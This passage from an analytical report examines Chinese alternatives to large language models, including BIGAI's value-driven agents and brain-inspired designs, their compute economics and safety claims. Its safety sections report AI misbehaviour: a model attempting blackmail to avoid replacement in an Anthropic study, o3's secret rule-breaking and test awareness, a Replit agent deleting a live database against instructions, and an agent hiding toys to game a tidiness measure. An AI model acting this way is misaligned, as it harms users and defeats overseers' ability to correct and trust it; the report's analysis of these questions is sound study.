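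Pu's praise was consistent with his earlier views, since he and Xu Bo had written in 2023 that LLMs point to a feasible approach to general AI. Xu's institute did change its method. Spiking networks there and elsewhere had mostly been small and built for particular tasks, but SpikingBrain and its successor are language models. Tsinghua similarly went from using its brain-inspired chips to steer a bicycle in 2019 to using them to help graphics processors run large models in 2026. Li Guoqi still holds his thesis and hopes to give each artificial neuron richer dynamics, but his group's evidence now comes from LLMs.

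Meanwhile, LLM companies have reached some of the same designs without starting from the brain. At the January conference, Yang Zhilin, who heads Moonshot, described Kimi Linear, a model that uses a form of linear attention, as SpikingBrain does. Citing his own company's results, he said it ran six to ten times as fast as a model with full attention and was the first of its kind to do better on long tasks.

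## Can other designs get round the US lead in computing power?

Moonshot had a practical reason to reduce the computation that attention requires, because Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. The US government restricted exports of such chips to China in October 2022, and American companies also spend far more on computing. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, a total that has since grown. It adds that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only computing power and the race to AGI mattered.

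Critics of scaling reply that computing power is the wrong thing to compete over, since more of it will not produce general intelligence, and that other designs need less of it. Some conclude that China can win by competing on something else. Any of these claims can be true without the others. A value-driven agent might be the right route to general intelligence and still need more chips than an LLM, and a design that needs less computing power might help American laboratories as much as Chinese ones.

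### Zhu and the confidence gap

Zhu Songchun made the strategic case in a speech at Peking University on 11 January 2025 and in an interview with Yuan published the next day. He accepted that general AI depends on data, computing power and chips, but thought the competition was even more a struggle for global confidence and control of the narrative (叙事权).

In Zhu's account, Americans present data, computing power and chips as barriers that no other country can overcome. People and companies elsewhere lose confidence, invest cautiously and innovate more slowly. International capital flows to the United States instead, where it pays for more research and widens the technological gap, so the belief that nobody can catch up is partly self-fulfilling. Zhu adds that some Chinese social media accounts exaggerate American strengths.

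He wants China to respond by "playing Go" (下围棋), which means attending to the whole position instead of isolated victories. In Go, a player who loses a corner can still win by taking more territory elsewhere. He also quoted a maxim associated with Mao Zedong, 你打你的、我打我的, literally "you fight your way, I fight mine". In July 2026 he said that chips matter but are not the only bottleneck.

The Go analogy works only if China can compete in the other areas without winning in computing power. But researchers with more chips can also run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms, so a lead in computing power can affect competition in the other areas too.

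His argument about confidence has some support. DeepSeek's success later that month suggests that many people had underrated Chinese laboratories, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats the race as an idea that interested parties promoted. But the chip barrier is partly legal. The same article describes the 2022 controls as covering chips, semiconductor equipment and model weights, and more confidence would not get a Chinese company any of these.

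Zhu also lists China's advantages, including a complete industrial system and a large population that supplies "massive data resources" for training models. Massive data is an odd advantage for an advocate of "small data, big task" to claim, because it is most useful to companies that build large models.

Zhang Bo's version is milder. His 2024 CGTN interview is captioned, in Du's script, with the question of how China can use its strengths to advance AI when computing power is limited. His scheme of four elements (knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power) suggests making up for a shortage of one with more of the others. That is a plausible strategy for a country short of chips, but it still treats the shortage as a handicap, since computing power is one of the four.

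### Solar panels and the American portfolio

Hannas and colleagues make a similar argument as a warning to American readers. They consider it dangerously misleading to assume that both countries are competing in the same way, because model size matters much less in the Chinese programmes they studied. Their example is solar power. In the early 2000s the Chinese government decided to lead the world in solar panels, and its policies and investment built up a domestic industry. Innovation and economies of scale followed, and China now makes at least 75 per cent of the world's panels. They think a strategic decision to invest in alternatives to LLMs might repeat this success in a more important field.

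The analogy fits China's large-model and robot companies better than it fits BIGAI. When China began its solar push, engineers already knew that the panels worked and could measure progress by the cost per watt. China succeeded by making this proven technology cheaper and in huge quantities. Nobody has shown that value-driven agents or brain emulation lead to general intelligence, so there is no proven product to make cheaper. LLM companies are closer to the solar case because they improve a known technology by investing at scale.

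The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* lists solar among the Chinese industries in which scattered investment has led to redundant projects and overcapacity. It describes the same pattern in AI, and cites the Party secretary of Guangxi, who declared that his province, which matters little to the national AI industry, "cannot be absent". State support for many approaches at once can lead to many projects that duplicate the same approach.

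CSET's advice that the US government fund alternatives to an LLM "monoculture" is easier to defend than its analogy. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired US general, had written articles praising China for applying AI while America chases AGI. CSET replied in a later commentary that China does both, and backs several routes to AGI with national resources. According to CSET's *China's Next Level AI Could Overtake US*, Hannas told *Newsweek* that spending billions more on data centres is not enough.

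The strongest argument for such a portfolio is that the alternatives are cheap. BIGAI reportedly received several hundred million dollars for five years. A similar American programme costing $200 million a year would take about 0.03 per cent of the $650 billion that four companies planned to spend in 2026, so even a small chance of success could justify it. This argument does not imply that China is about to win, since a cheap programme can be worth funding even if it will probably fail.

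The term "monoculture" also exaggerates how uniform American research is. Qian notes, for example, that Google DeepMind and World Labs are building world models. China is also still pursuing the mainstream approach, and Hannas, Chang and Chou acknowledge in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that large models still take a significant part of its AI investment.

### Who benefits from the argument

Qian argues that if automating software research is the main route to AGI, China's shortage of chips is a central bottleneck. Chinese scientists therefore have an incentive to favour theories in which computing power is not decisive and AGI is distant enough for the country's chip supply to improve. She applies the same reasoning to the United States, which has plenty of chips but less manufacturing, and whose leading laboratories expect AGI to come from software. These incentives do not make either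 theory false, but they are a reason to ask for evidence beyond its supporters' convictions.

BIGAI presents its approach as a matter of principle, and CSET also describes the institute as avoiding very large language models "by choice". Zhu gave up on large datasets and founded BIGAI well before the 2022 controls, so the shortage of chips cannot have produced his theory. It may, however, have made officials more willing to listen to him.

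He is open about wanting to raise national confidence. Because he believes that confidence itself produces progress, he has a reason to sound more certain than the evidence allows. If he is right, an optimistic claim could attract investment whether or not it is true.

He has said less about funding, but his recommendations would clearly help his own institute. In the interview he called for reforms to evaluation and incentives, a "small data, big task" research direction, and strong teams that avoid destructive competition. BIGAI describes itself in similar terms in its brochure for the World Robot Conference, where it calls its organisation a "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制).

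### Less data can mean more computing

A system that needs less data may need more computing power, because it can often save one by using more of the other. Yet the claim that other designs need less computing power often rests on their needing less data. AlphaGo Zero studied no human games and instead played millions against itself. *Absolute Zero* trained a model without human questions, but the model had to write its own and attempt each one several times.

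An agent that plans faces the same trade. Suppose that Tongtong could choose among 10 actions at each step and wanted to compare every possible plan of six steps:

10^6 = 1,000,000 plans

If an agent could choose between ten actions at each step, planning eight steps ahead would mean comparing 100 million sequences of actions. Programmers use rules and learned judgment to skip most of these, but planning further ahead still takes more computing power. The agent would also need to predict the result of each action, and realistically simulating cloth, liquids or other people takes a lot of computing power.

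The best evidence that general intelligence can run on little power is biological. The human brain uses about 20 watts, and the brain of Zhu's crow uses less than one. This shows that an efficient design exists, but not that BIGAI has found one or that it would work on the chips engineers can buy.

BIGAI advertises "powerful" computing support to recruits. Its brochure lists a high-performance GPU platform, along with platforms for simulation and robot training. BIGAI does not publish the size of the GPU platform or the amount of computing used to build Tongtong. Without those figures and an LLM's results on the same tasks, nobody can check whether the agent needs less computing than an LLM for what it does.

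### A chip for general AI

BIGAI's plan for a chip is also hard to reconcile with the idea of leaving the hardware race. Its affiliate 通智芯片 ("Tongzhi Chip") promises the world's first chip dedicated to general AI, and hopes to provide the computing base for the AGI era and reshape a trillion-yuan market.

An ordinary processor uses time and energy to move a model's parameters from memory to its arithmetic circuits. The planned chip would avoid much of this movement by computing where the data is stored (存算一体). It would also combine several kinds of memory to hold more data, which the company says suits very large "mixture of experts" models. Like the larger SpikingBrain, these models use only some of their blocks at a time but have to keep them all ready, so they can run out of memory before they run out of computing power. The company also promises early compatibility with Nvidia's CUDA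 software, so developers could move existing AI programs to the chip with less rewriting.

If BIGAI's agents needed little computing power, the company would have less need for its own chip. An efficient chip could still be justified for modest amounts of computing, because a robot has a small battery and must react within milliseconds, and BIGAI does advertise low power and millisecond responses. But a chip that suits very large models also competes on computing power. BIGAI's brochure doesn't include the chip's speed, manufacturing process or release date. An unusual design would not solve the problem of production either, because the US controls cover the equipment for making advanced chips.

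Peking University has a separate programme, the Center for AGI-Chips, led by Yuchao Yang. Its researchers are developing brain-inspired devices, circuits and software in response to AI's demands for computing power and energy, according to the university's *Centers for Artificial General Intelligence*. They treat computing power as an engineering problem, which is more modest than trying to make it irrelevant.

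### DeepSeek saved computing power without leaving the race

The March 2025 feature in *Science* that BIGAI supported opens by crediting DeepSeek with building a rival to ChatGPT for under $6 million, with a fraction of the processing power. It describes this as a welcome development for Zhu. DeepSeek's success did weaken the belief that only the richest companies can build leading models, but it gives much less support to Zhu's kind of AI.

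The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the language model on which it built R1. The company counted about 2.79 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

This sum covers only the final training run, priced at rental rates. DeepSeek's report excludes earlier research and test runs, and the sum also leaves out the cost of buying and housing a cluster. The feature is therefore wrong to imply that this was the price of building a chatbot from nothing.

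Even so, V3 matched or beat the biggest version of Llama 3.1 on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported, with about an eleventh of the chip time. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for training that model, on the similar but better-connected H100. Part of the reduction came from a mixture of experts, which uses 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters for each token. V3 is still a transformer trained on trillions of tokens of text, so DeepSeek made the large-model approach more efficient without replacing it.

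Other Chinese companies have done the same. One common method is quantisation, the rounding that SpikingBrain's spikes resemble. A model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes if each parameter uses 16 bits, 7 at 8 bits and 3.5 at 4 bits. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alibaba's methods can halve the memory its Qwen models need without loss of performance, and that Moonshot builds 4-bit arithmetic into training. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in written testimony that some research has found that extremely coarse rounding makes models worse.

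Brookings notes that part of Chinese models' performance may come from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Some of their apparent efficiency may therefore exist because the stronger model's owner has already paid for much of the learning. A laboratory that relies on distillation can build its own model cheaply, but only after somebody else has built the expensive one.

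### A cheaper method helps both sides

A method that saves computing power does not necessarily reduce the US lead. In an invented example, a Chinese laboratory has one unit of computing power and an American one has ten. The Chinese researchers discover and publish a method that lets each unit do the work of five, and the Americans adopt it. The table shows how many units each laboratory would need to do the same work with the old method.

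| Stage | Chinese laboratory | American laboratory | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 1 | 10 | 10 times |
| Only the Chinese laboratory uses the method | 5 | 10 | 2 times |
| Both use it | 5 | 50 | 10 times |

Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, a tenfold lead in computing power gives the American laboratory a loss about 11 per cent lower than the Chinese laboratory's, while a twofold lead gives it a loss about 3 per cent lower. Reducing the lead from tenfold to twofold therefore brings the Chinese laboratory much closer for a while, but then the old gap returns.

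The discovery is still valuable to the laboratory that made it. If a useful coding assistant takes four units of work, the Chinese laboratory can now build one, which it could not do before, whatever the Americans build with their 50 units. That may be enough for a government that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals, but it is not enough for a laboratory that wants to reach general intelligence first.

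The result changes if a method gains nothing from extra computing power. Suppose a new kind of agent reaches its full ability with one unit of computing power, and nine more units add nothing. The American lead in chips would then be worthless for that design. Zhu's argument depends on this case, which would show that computing power was the wrong thing to compete on. But it would not by itself let China win, because an American laboratory that copied the design would reach the same ceiling.

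The evidence so far does not point to a limit beyond which more computing power stops helping these designs. The *Absolute Zero* method gained more with larger starting models. The head of Moore Threads expects robot models to need clusters of thousands of graphics cards, though the company sells those cards. SpikingBrain was converted from an existing model on Chinese chips, which reduced the dependence on American hardware, but the existing model came from ordinary large-scale training.

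### What rivals cannot copy quickly

A published method may spread slowly if using it takes years of preparation. CSET's best reason for worry is that American companies have committed so much to LLMs that they may struggle to change course. If general intelligence turned out to need a detailed theory of values, a simulated society and staff who know both, a rival could not assemble these in a few months. But BIGAI has published much of its theory, and American companies could afford to hire people who understand it. A head start would then last only until those companies accepted that they were on the wrong path.

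Embodied AI offers China a more durable advantage. Qian describes it as a potential way to leapfrog, because China's factories and large-scale deployment would become structural strengths. Reading how a robot learned to fold clothes does not give a competitor a supply chain that builds robots cheaply or the experience of thousands of machines at work. If general intelligence depends on such experience, manufacturing could matter as much as chips.

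That version of the argument depends on the claim that general intelligence needs a body, and the evidence for that is still weak. It also depends on China putting its robots to work, but most of its humanoids still do far less than a human worker. Their makers mostly rely on Nvidia for chips and software, so for now China depends partly on American hardware even in the field where it would have the advantage.

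## Are these designs safer than large models?

Even if these designs give China no lasting advantage in computing power, they might be worth building if people could trust them more than large language models (LLMs). BIGAI, Zhang Bo's group at Tsinghua and Zeng Yi at CASIA all argue that their designs would be more trustworthy. BIGAI wants people to be able to read and set an agent's values. Zhang's group expects written knowledge to make a machine's behaviour reliable and easy to explain. Zeng thinks a machine with a brain-like mind could learn to care about others.

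### Three arguments

BIGAI's argument starts from Zhu Songchun's account of trust, which Hannas and colleagues quote. He thinks that people fear large models because they do not trust them, and that trust requires confidence in a system's ability and agreement with its values. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. People can trust an AI system only if it is capable and shares their values.
2. An LLM has no separate place for its values, so nobody can look them up or set them directly.
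3. A value-driven agent keeps its values in a component of its own, V, which determines what it does.
4. People can therefore inspect the agent's values, correct them, and rely on the agent to follow them.

Zhu made a similar argument in a 2023 discussion with Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley. He said that people would be better equipped to control agents if they could explicitly represent the agents' cognitive architecture, according to the feature in *Science* that BIGAI supported. The argument depends on the third premise, that V holds values in a form people understand and drives the agent's behaviour. BIGAI's theory does not specify how V scores a scene. If engineers use a large neural network for this, people will be able to read the scores but not the reasons for them.

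The Tsinghua argument is about how a system reasons:

1. Neural networks fail unpredictably because they learn recurring fragments of their data instead of meaningful parts.
2. People think in concepts, so they can follow and check a machine that reasons with the same concepts.
3. A machine could turn what it perceives into such concepts, with knowledge as a guide.
4. Its behaviour would then be robust and people could explain it.

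Zhang and colleagues think that this would fix the cause of both problems. But they admit they cannot yet be sure that concepts a machine learns by interacting with its surroundings would mean the same as a person's. A robot could therefore follow a readable rule against harming people and still have a different idea of harm. Robustness is also only part of safety, because a robust weapon reliably hits its target no matter who chose it. The group's best evidence comes from its part-based classifier ROCK, which only recognizes objects.

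Zeng's argument begins with a doubt about the usual approach, in which people impose their values on a machine:

1. Imposed values are not enough for a system that can change itself, because it may change its goals or learn to deceive people.
2. Moral behaviour in people grows out of a sense of self, the ability to tell oneself from others, and empathy.
3. A machine that copies the brain's mechanisms could develop in the same way.
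4. Such a machine would behave well of its own accord.

In his slides, Zeng sets out eight steps from self-perception to moral decisions. He calls the first steps passive and the last ones active. His group has modelled some of the early steps, and he describes its work on altruism as "very initial".

The order of the steps is itself a problem. Cognitive empathy, which is knowing what others think and feel, comes before emotional empathy, which is sharing their feelings. A machine that stopped between the two would be good at reading people but indifferent to them, which would help it deceive them. Completing the path does not guarantee good behaviour either, since most people have all these capacities and some still do terrible things.

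In addition to relying on empathy, Zeng calls for "meaningful and sufficient human control" in his slides, although he wonders whether human control could itself bring catastrophe. He argues that human values will have to adapt to a society shared with AI, and that this will be harder than aligning AI with people. If he is right, people will sometimes have to decide whether a machine that disagrees with them has gone wrong or is right about something they missed, and his proposal does not include a way to tell.

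### A game with three scouts

The most informative experiment behind any of these arguments comes from Zhu's side. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2022) studied whether robots can learn a person's values while working with her, and whether she can learn which values the robots have inferred. Zhu is the last of its nine authors, three of whom had posts at BIGAI.

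The "robots" were three simulated scouts in a browser game. They had to find a safe path across a 20-by-20 grid, most of it hidden until a scout came near. On the way they could pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting gold. A human commander received a mission that gave each goal a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The commander could not see the terrain directly or steer the scouts, and the scouts did not know the weights.

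In each round, every scout proposed a route, and the commander accepted or rejected each proposal. The scouts then revised their estimate of her weights and moved. Each scout could propose only one route per round, because otherwise she could have steered them by rejecting routes until they offered the one she wanted.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the scouts learned. They begin by giving each goal a weight of 0.25. One scout proposes a detour that would gain 4 points for investigating a device and lose 3 points for time. By the scouts' current estimate, the detour is worth

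0.25 × 4 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25

The scouts assume that the commander tends to accept worthwhile proposals but is not perfectly consistent:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · gain))

Here β measures her consistency. If β is 1, the scouts expect her to accept with a probability of 0.56. When she does accept, they change each weight by

η · (1 − P) · (the proposal's effect on that goal)

where η is the size of the learning step. With η at 0.05, the weight for devices rises by about 0.09 and the weight for time falls by about 0.07. After an adjustment that makes the weights add up to one again, devices have 0.33, time has 0.18, and the other two goals have about 0.24 each. An answer that the scouts had expected with near certainty would have changed the weights very little.

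The scouts also assume that the commander is trying to teach them. She has eight possible replies to three proposals, and the scouts calculate how each would have changed their estimate. They infer that she chose her reply because it brought them closer to the truth than the other seven would have, so they move their estimate slightly further in that direction. People make similar inferences in conversation. If someone says that some of the guests have left, listeners infer that others are still there, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

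The scouts always propose the routes that look best under their current estimate, although a route they were less sure of might yield more information. Yuan and colleagues designed them this way so that the proposals would show what the scouts currently valued. If all three scouts propose routes that skip devices important to the mission, the commander can see the mistake and reject the routes.

### What the scouts and the players learned

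The players were students at two University of California campuses, taking part for course credit. Of the 167 who passed a test on the rules, Yuan and colleagues excluded 19 for failing attention checks and then 13 as outliers, which left 135. They had randomly assigned the players to three groups, which ended up with 45 each. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also saw a short reason for each proposal, such as how well it would save time. The third saw a fuller explanation that included the drawbacks and how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing. The scouts learned in the same way in every group.

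To measure the scouts' success, the researchers compared their ranking of the four goals with the true ranking, using a statistic called Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Four goals make six pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one averages 0, and a reversed one scores −1. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ) / 2, but only approximately here, because some missions gave two goals equal weight.

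| What the players saw | τ for the scouts' ranking | Pairs in the right order, roughly | When players' estimates of the scouts' weights settled | Average length of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | 60% | No improvement | 20.8 minutes |
| Short explanations | 0.4 | 70% | Three-quarters through | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanations | 0.5 | 75% | Halfway | 32.3 minutes |

The groups differed only in the explanations, so the experiment is good evidence that explanations helped the scouts learn. How well the scouts learned did not differ significantly between short and full explanations, but full explanations gave the players a better idea of what the scouts valued. This supports part of BIGAI's case, since people who can see a machine's reasons give it more useful corrections.

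The scouts' absolute scores are less impressive. Yuan and colleagues report that, a quarter of the way through the game, the scouts in all three groups had correctly ranked at least 60 per cent of the goals' importance. If that is the share of pairs of goals ranked correctly, guessing would give 50 per cent. BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023) omits the 60 per cent figure and reports that the robot "aligned with the human user's value function" by that point.

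The ranking also doesn't measure how much more one goal matters than another. Suppose the true weights are 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the scouts estimate 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. They would score a perfect 1 while treating the goals as almost equally important, and they would waste a lot of time collecting gold.

Players whose scouts had learned their values better did not trust the scouts more, which is awkward for Zhu, who says that shared values are the core of trust between people. Yuan and colleagues suggest that players had little reason to distrust the scouts, which always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake. That is plausible, but it means that the game could not test trust where safety is at stake.

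### What the game leaves out

The scouts' weights were only an estimate of the commander's, so they had no interests of their own that could conflict with her wishes. BIGAI's general agents are supposed to have needs of their own, and the game does not show what happens when those needs conflict with what a person wants.

The designers had also chosen the four goals in advance. The weights on those goals add up to one, so the scouts had to estimate only three numbers, which is far easier than learning what a family cares about. The method assumes that the commander is cooperative. If she wanted to misuse the scouts, they would learn that just as readily.

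Yuan and colleagues leave open for future work whether better-aligned scouts are more successful in their missions. They call their study a first step, and say the method would need changes when the value of an outcome is not a simple weighted sum.

The way the system chose its explanations would need watching outside a game. After each round, the players rated how satisfied they were, and the system used the ratings to decide what kind of explanation to give next. This was fairly harmless in the game because the system filled set templates with its own calculations. A more capable agent that learned from such ratings might come to favour flattering explanations over accurate ones.

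### The Beijing safety laboratory

BIGAI also takes part in the Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Standards (人工智能安全与标准北京市重点实验室), which three institutions run together. In its brochure for the World Robot Conference, BIGAI describes a chain of protection with three stages:

- **Modelling values.** Researchers work on the theory of general AI, including causal and value-driven agents, and on ways to evaluate safety. They aim to make an agent's values and its physical actions safe from the start.
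- **Aligning outputs.** They develop "superalignment", which means keeping very capable systems in line with human wishes. It combines supervision from outside with mechanisms inside the system, and covers what a system says and decides.
- **Regulating behaviour.** They study ethical tests, safety grades and laws for robots with bodies, especially humanoids.

In a robot that looks after an elderly man, the first stage might give his safety more weight than a tidy flat. The second would check the robot's decisions and what it tells him, and the third would settle what tests it must pass and who is liable if it knocks him over. The plan is sensible partly because it does not rely on V alone. Outside supervision and legal limits would be much less necessary if a readable value system were enough.

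The practical results that BIGAI lists come mostly from work on large models. The laboratory was a core member of a 2024 cyber defence exercise run by the Ministry of Public Security, where it used a platform that attacks large models to find their weaknesses. It has also supplied expert proposals for AI legislation and published a standard for the lawful use of large models' training data, which BIGAI says is the first of its kind in China. The brochure lists no comparable result for a value-driven agent.

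The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment is a separate body with a similar name. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads it, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. The laboratory aims to control the risks of frontier models and guide superintelligence towards "harmonious coexistence with humanity", according to Liu Chao Lab's *Laboratory Profile*.

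### When a readable value is wrong

Suppose the household agent from BIGAI's theory values tidiness, and its designers measure tidiness by the number of objects visible on the floor. An inspector reads V, finds a weight of 0.5 on tidiness and sees nothing wrong. The agent then pushes the toys under the carpet, because the value the inspector read did not measure what the designers meant by tidiness.

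BIGAI can reply that a fault in a separate component is easier to repair. Once someone finds the dirt under the carpet, the designers can change the agent's measure of tidiness without changing its other abilities. An LLM's developers may have to retrain the model without knowing what else will change. Easier repair is an advantage when people notice the fault before it does much damage.

Some faults will appear only when the agent becomes more capable. Suppose that the value function V scores every option with a random error of about 0.1, and that all the options are equally good. The agent chooses the option with the highest score, which will tend to be one whose score is too high. With 10 options, the chosen option's score is too high by about 0.15 on average, and with 10,000 options by about 0.39. A more capable agent can think of more options, so a value function that was safe enough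 when the agent was less capable may not be safe enough later, even though nobody has changed it.

BIGAI's design also helps somewhat here, because the agent represents the scene it plans to bring about. People could examine that scene before the agent acts and notice that the toys are under the carpet. But an agent that does hundreds of things a day would soon exhaust the people checking its plans.

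### Agents that choose their own tasks

An agent that sets its own tasks has more opportunities to do harm than a program that waits for a request, and it can start something dangerous when nobody is watching. BIGAI presents autonomy as an advantage of Tongtong over large models. That may well be true in a home, where an agent that acts unprompted can take scissors away from a toddler.

In the discussion with Russell, Zhu proposed to "gradually loosen the capability and value space of agents". He compared this with keeping robots in a cage at first and slowly giving them more permissions, as cities have done with driverless cars on particular roads. This is reasonable, but developers can do the same with an LLM agent by restricting its tools, accounts and network access, so it gives no reason to prefer BIGAI's design.

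Inspectors also learn less from caging an agent whose values are meant to grow, because its good behaviour at one level does not show how it will behave after it acquires the values of the next. They would have to examine V again after every important change.

### Opaque parts in a transparent design

V scores a parse graph of the scene, which a neural network is likely to build, and people cannot read that network even if they can read V. If the network mistakes a sleeping baby for a doll, an agent with excellent values may put the baby in the toy box. Tsinghua's ROCK has the same weakness because its rules depend on a neural network's labels.

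The mixture may still be better than a single opaque network. After the accident with the baby, an engineer could look at the parse graph, find the label "doll" and know that perception had failed rather than the values. This works only if all the important information passes through the graph. If a network chose the agent's movements directly from camera images, the graph would no longer explain them. Tong Brain, BIGAI's robot software, already uses learned policies of this kind, so its readable layer may not explain all of its behaviour.

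### Large models since 2025

Zhu calls LLMs uninterpretable by nature, and Hannas and colleagues expected in January 2025 that they would probably remain black boxes. Research has since weakened Zhu's claim. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the American company Anthropic traced how one of their models found the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features inside the network that stood for Texas, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This showed that the features influenced the answer. BIGAI would need the same kind of evidence to show that V drives Tongtong. But the researchers found their method satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

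Researchers also made progress on alignment. Hannas and colleagues doubted that developers could train a consistent set of values into an LLM, citing a study in which the same model gave very different answers to an ethical dilemma depending on the language of the question. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, reported that they had trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Secret rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent. The researchers also found that the models recognised more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the fall.

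Written rules of this kind also state values that anyone can inspect and a developer can edit, as with V. The difficulty is making sure that the model follows them. BIGAI's partners evidently think outsiders can study an LLM's values. In June 2024, Peking University announced ValueBench, a test of LLMs' values from the laboratory it shares with BIGAI. However, such tests measure a model's answers, and a model may answer well but act badly.

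Experiments with LLM agents give good reason to worry about the safety of large models. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in invented companies. In one scenario, a model with access to the company's email learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of the runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure does not predict how often this would happen in an ordinary office. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a user's live database after he had told it to change nothing.

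These failures support Zhu's complaint that capable models do not reliably share their users' values. They are much weaker evidence that his alternative is safer. The agents failed when they had tools, access and freedom to act, and BIGAI wants its agents to have the same things. Tongtong has mostly run in a simulator, where it could not blackmail anyone or delete a company's records, so the lack of similar incidents is little evidence that its design is safer.

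BIGAI claims that Tongtong is easier to interpret than large models, but its brochure gives no figures. None of the three programmes' studies described here compares the safety of its design with that of an LLM under equal conditions. The closest comparison is ROCK's lead over ordinary image networks, which are not language models. A fair test would put Tongtong and an LLM agent in the same simulated home with the same permitted actions. Some scenes would include temptations and conflicts, such as a visitor asking the agent to hand a child some scissors. The examiners could count harmful actions, and could also show inspectors each system's readable parts and ask them to predict what it would do next. If V makes an agent transparent, the inspectors should predict Tongtong's behaviour better than the LLM's, even when they can read the LLM's written rules and reasoning.

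### Whose values?

Even an agent that followed its values perfectly would be safe only for people who could live with those values. In the scout game, the researchers assigned each commander's weights, so the question of who should choose them did not arise, but it would in a home. If an elderly woman stops taking her medicine and asks her robot not to tell her son, the robot needs weights for her privacy and her health. She, her son, the manufacturer and the government might each choose different weights, and being able to read them does not settle who should choose.

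Zhu presents the values he has in mind as human ones. He complains that LLMs lack human emotions and values, and says that large models can be safe in areas important to the economy and people's livelihood only if they understand human values. The feature in *Science* connects his agents with the golden rule. But Zhu also thinks Chinese philosophy is crucial to making AI beneficial. BIGAI goes further in its brochure, describing Chinese values and ethical norms as closer to the "ultimate social ethics" (终极社会伦理) towards which human civilisation is evolving. The brochure offers no argument for this that would persuade someone from another tradition.

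In Hannas and colleagues' reading, China's rulers fear that large models will undermine their authority, because the models are hard to control and censor. They think Zhu's agents would solve this problem, since "socialist Party values" would drive the agents from within and reinforce the state's ideology, "potentially forever".

The phrase about Party values is theirs, and they quote no remark in which Zhu mentions the Party or socialism. But his position makes their concern reasonable. He sits on a national political advisory body, his institute depends on state support, and he says AI should serve national needs. A component designed to hold values would also be a convenient place for a government to install its own values.

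China may not need value-driven agents for this purpose. The government's 2023 rules for generative AI already require services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese companies train and filter their LLMs accordingly. "Potentially forever" is also hard to reconcile with BIGAI's theory, in which an agent's values change as it develops, although a government could order engineers to freeze them.

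Readable values could make political control easier to detect. If an agent's V gave a high weight to loyalty to the authorities, an outside inspector could find it there, whereas detecting the same bias in an LLM might take thousands of questions. This works only if outsiders are allowed to inspect V, and BIGAI's brochure does not give the weights of Tongtong's values.

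## What the proponents expect: timelines and risk

These safety questions are more urgent the sooner someone builds a general AI. Of the four scientists most closely linked to the alternative programmes, only Huang Tiejun has given a rough date, about 2045. Zhu Songchun, Zhang Bo and Zeng Yi have discussed the stakes and what governments should do. Zhu worries most about China falling behind, Zhang about networks that people already cannot control, and Zeng about machines that could become more capable than people and turn against them.

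### Zhu Songchun and the atomic bomb

In March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT appeared, Zhu submitted a proposal to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the national advisory body on which he sits. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*, he asked China to give AGI the status of "two bombs, one satellite", its nuclear and space programme. He has also compared his own institute's project to that programme.

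Zhu called AGI the "strategic high ground" of international competition in science and technology for the next ten to twenty years. He compared its influence to that of an atomic bomb in information technology. He expected it to disrupt military affairs, industry, the management of society and "cognitive confrontation", roughly the struggle to influence what people think. The ten to twenty years are the period of competition, and the proposal does not forecast when anyone will win it.

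He warned that the gap between China and the United States might keep widening. He therefore wanted the state to plan groups of research centres, companies and investment funds under Chinese control, covering every stage from research to industry. ChinaTalk's account of the proposal includes no safety measures.

The comparison with the bomb fits Zhu's request for money and urgency better than it fits his view of the science. When China began its nuclear programme, other countries had already exploded nuclear weapons, so Chinese scientists knew the goal was reachable. Zhu considers the best-funded route to AGI a dead end and has urged China to explore several others at once. A crash programme is harder to justify when nobody knows which route works. He also uses the bomb only as a symbol of national power, although its history is just as much about the need for controls.

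Zhu later warned of "chaotic investment" in Chinese AI and called for breakthroughs in theory and philosophy instead of following Western paths, according to Cai (2025) in *'Giving machines a heart'*. His complaint that most people use the term AGI to raise funds also applies to his own 2023 proposal. In his January 2025 interview with Yuan, he asked for better public education about general AI, which he described as a grand scientific and social project. He also suggested using large social simulators to explore ways of governing that suit China.

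On risk, Zhu mainly discusses public distrust of large models, which is where his safety argument begins. Yuan reports that the Tong Test also offers "proactive solutions" to problems of safety and governance. Apart from proposing to loosen agents' permissions gradually, Zhu has said little about what might happen if a very capable agent's values were wrong.

### Zhang Bo and the loss of control

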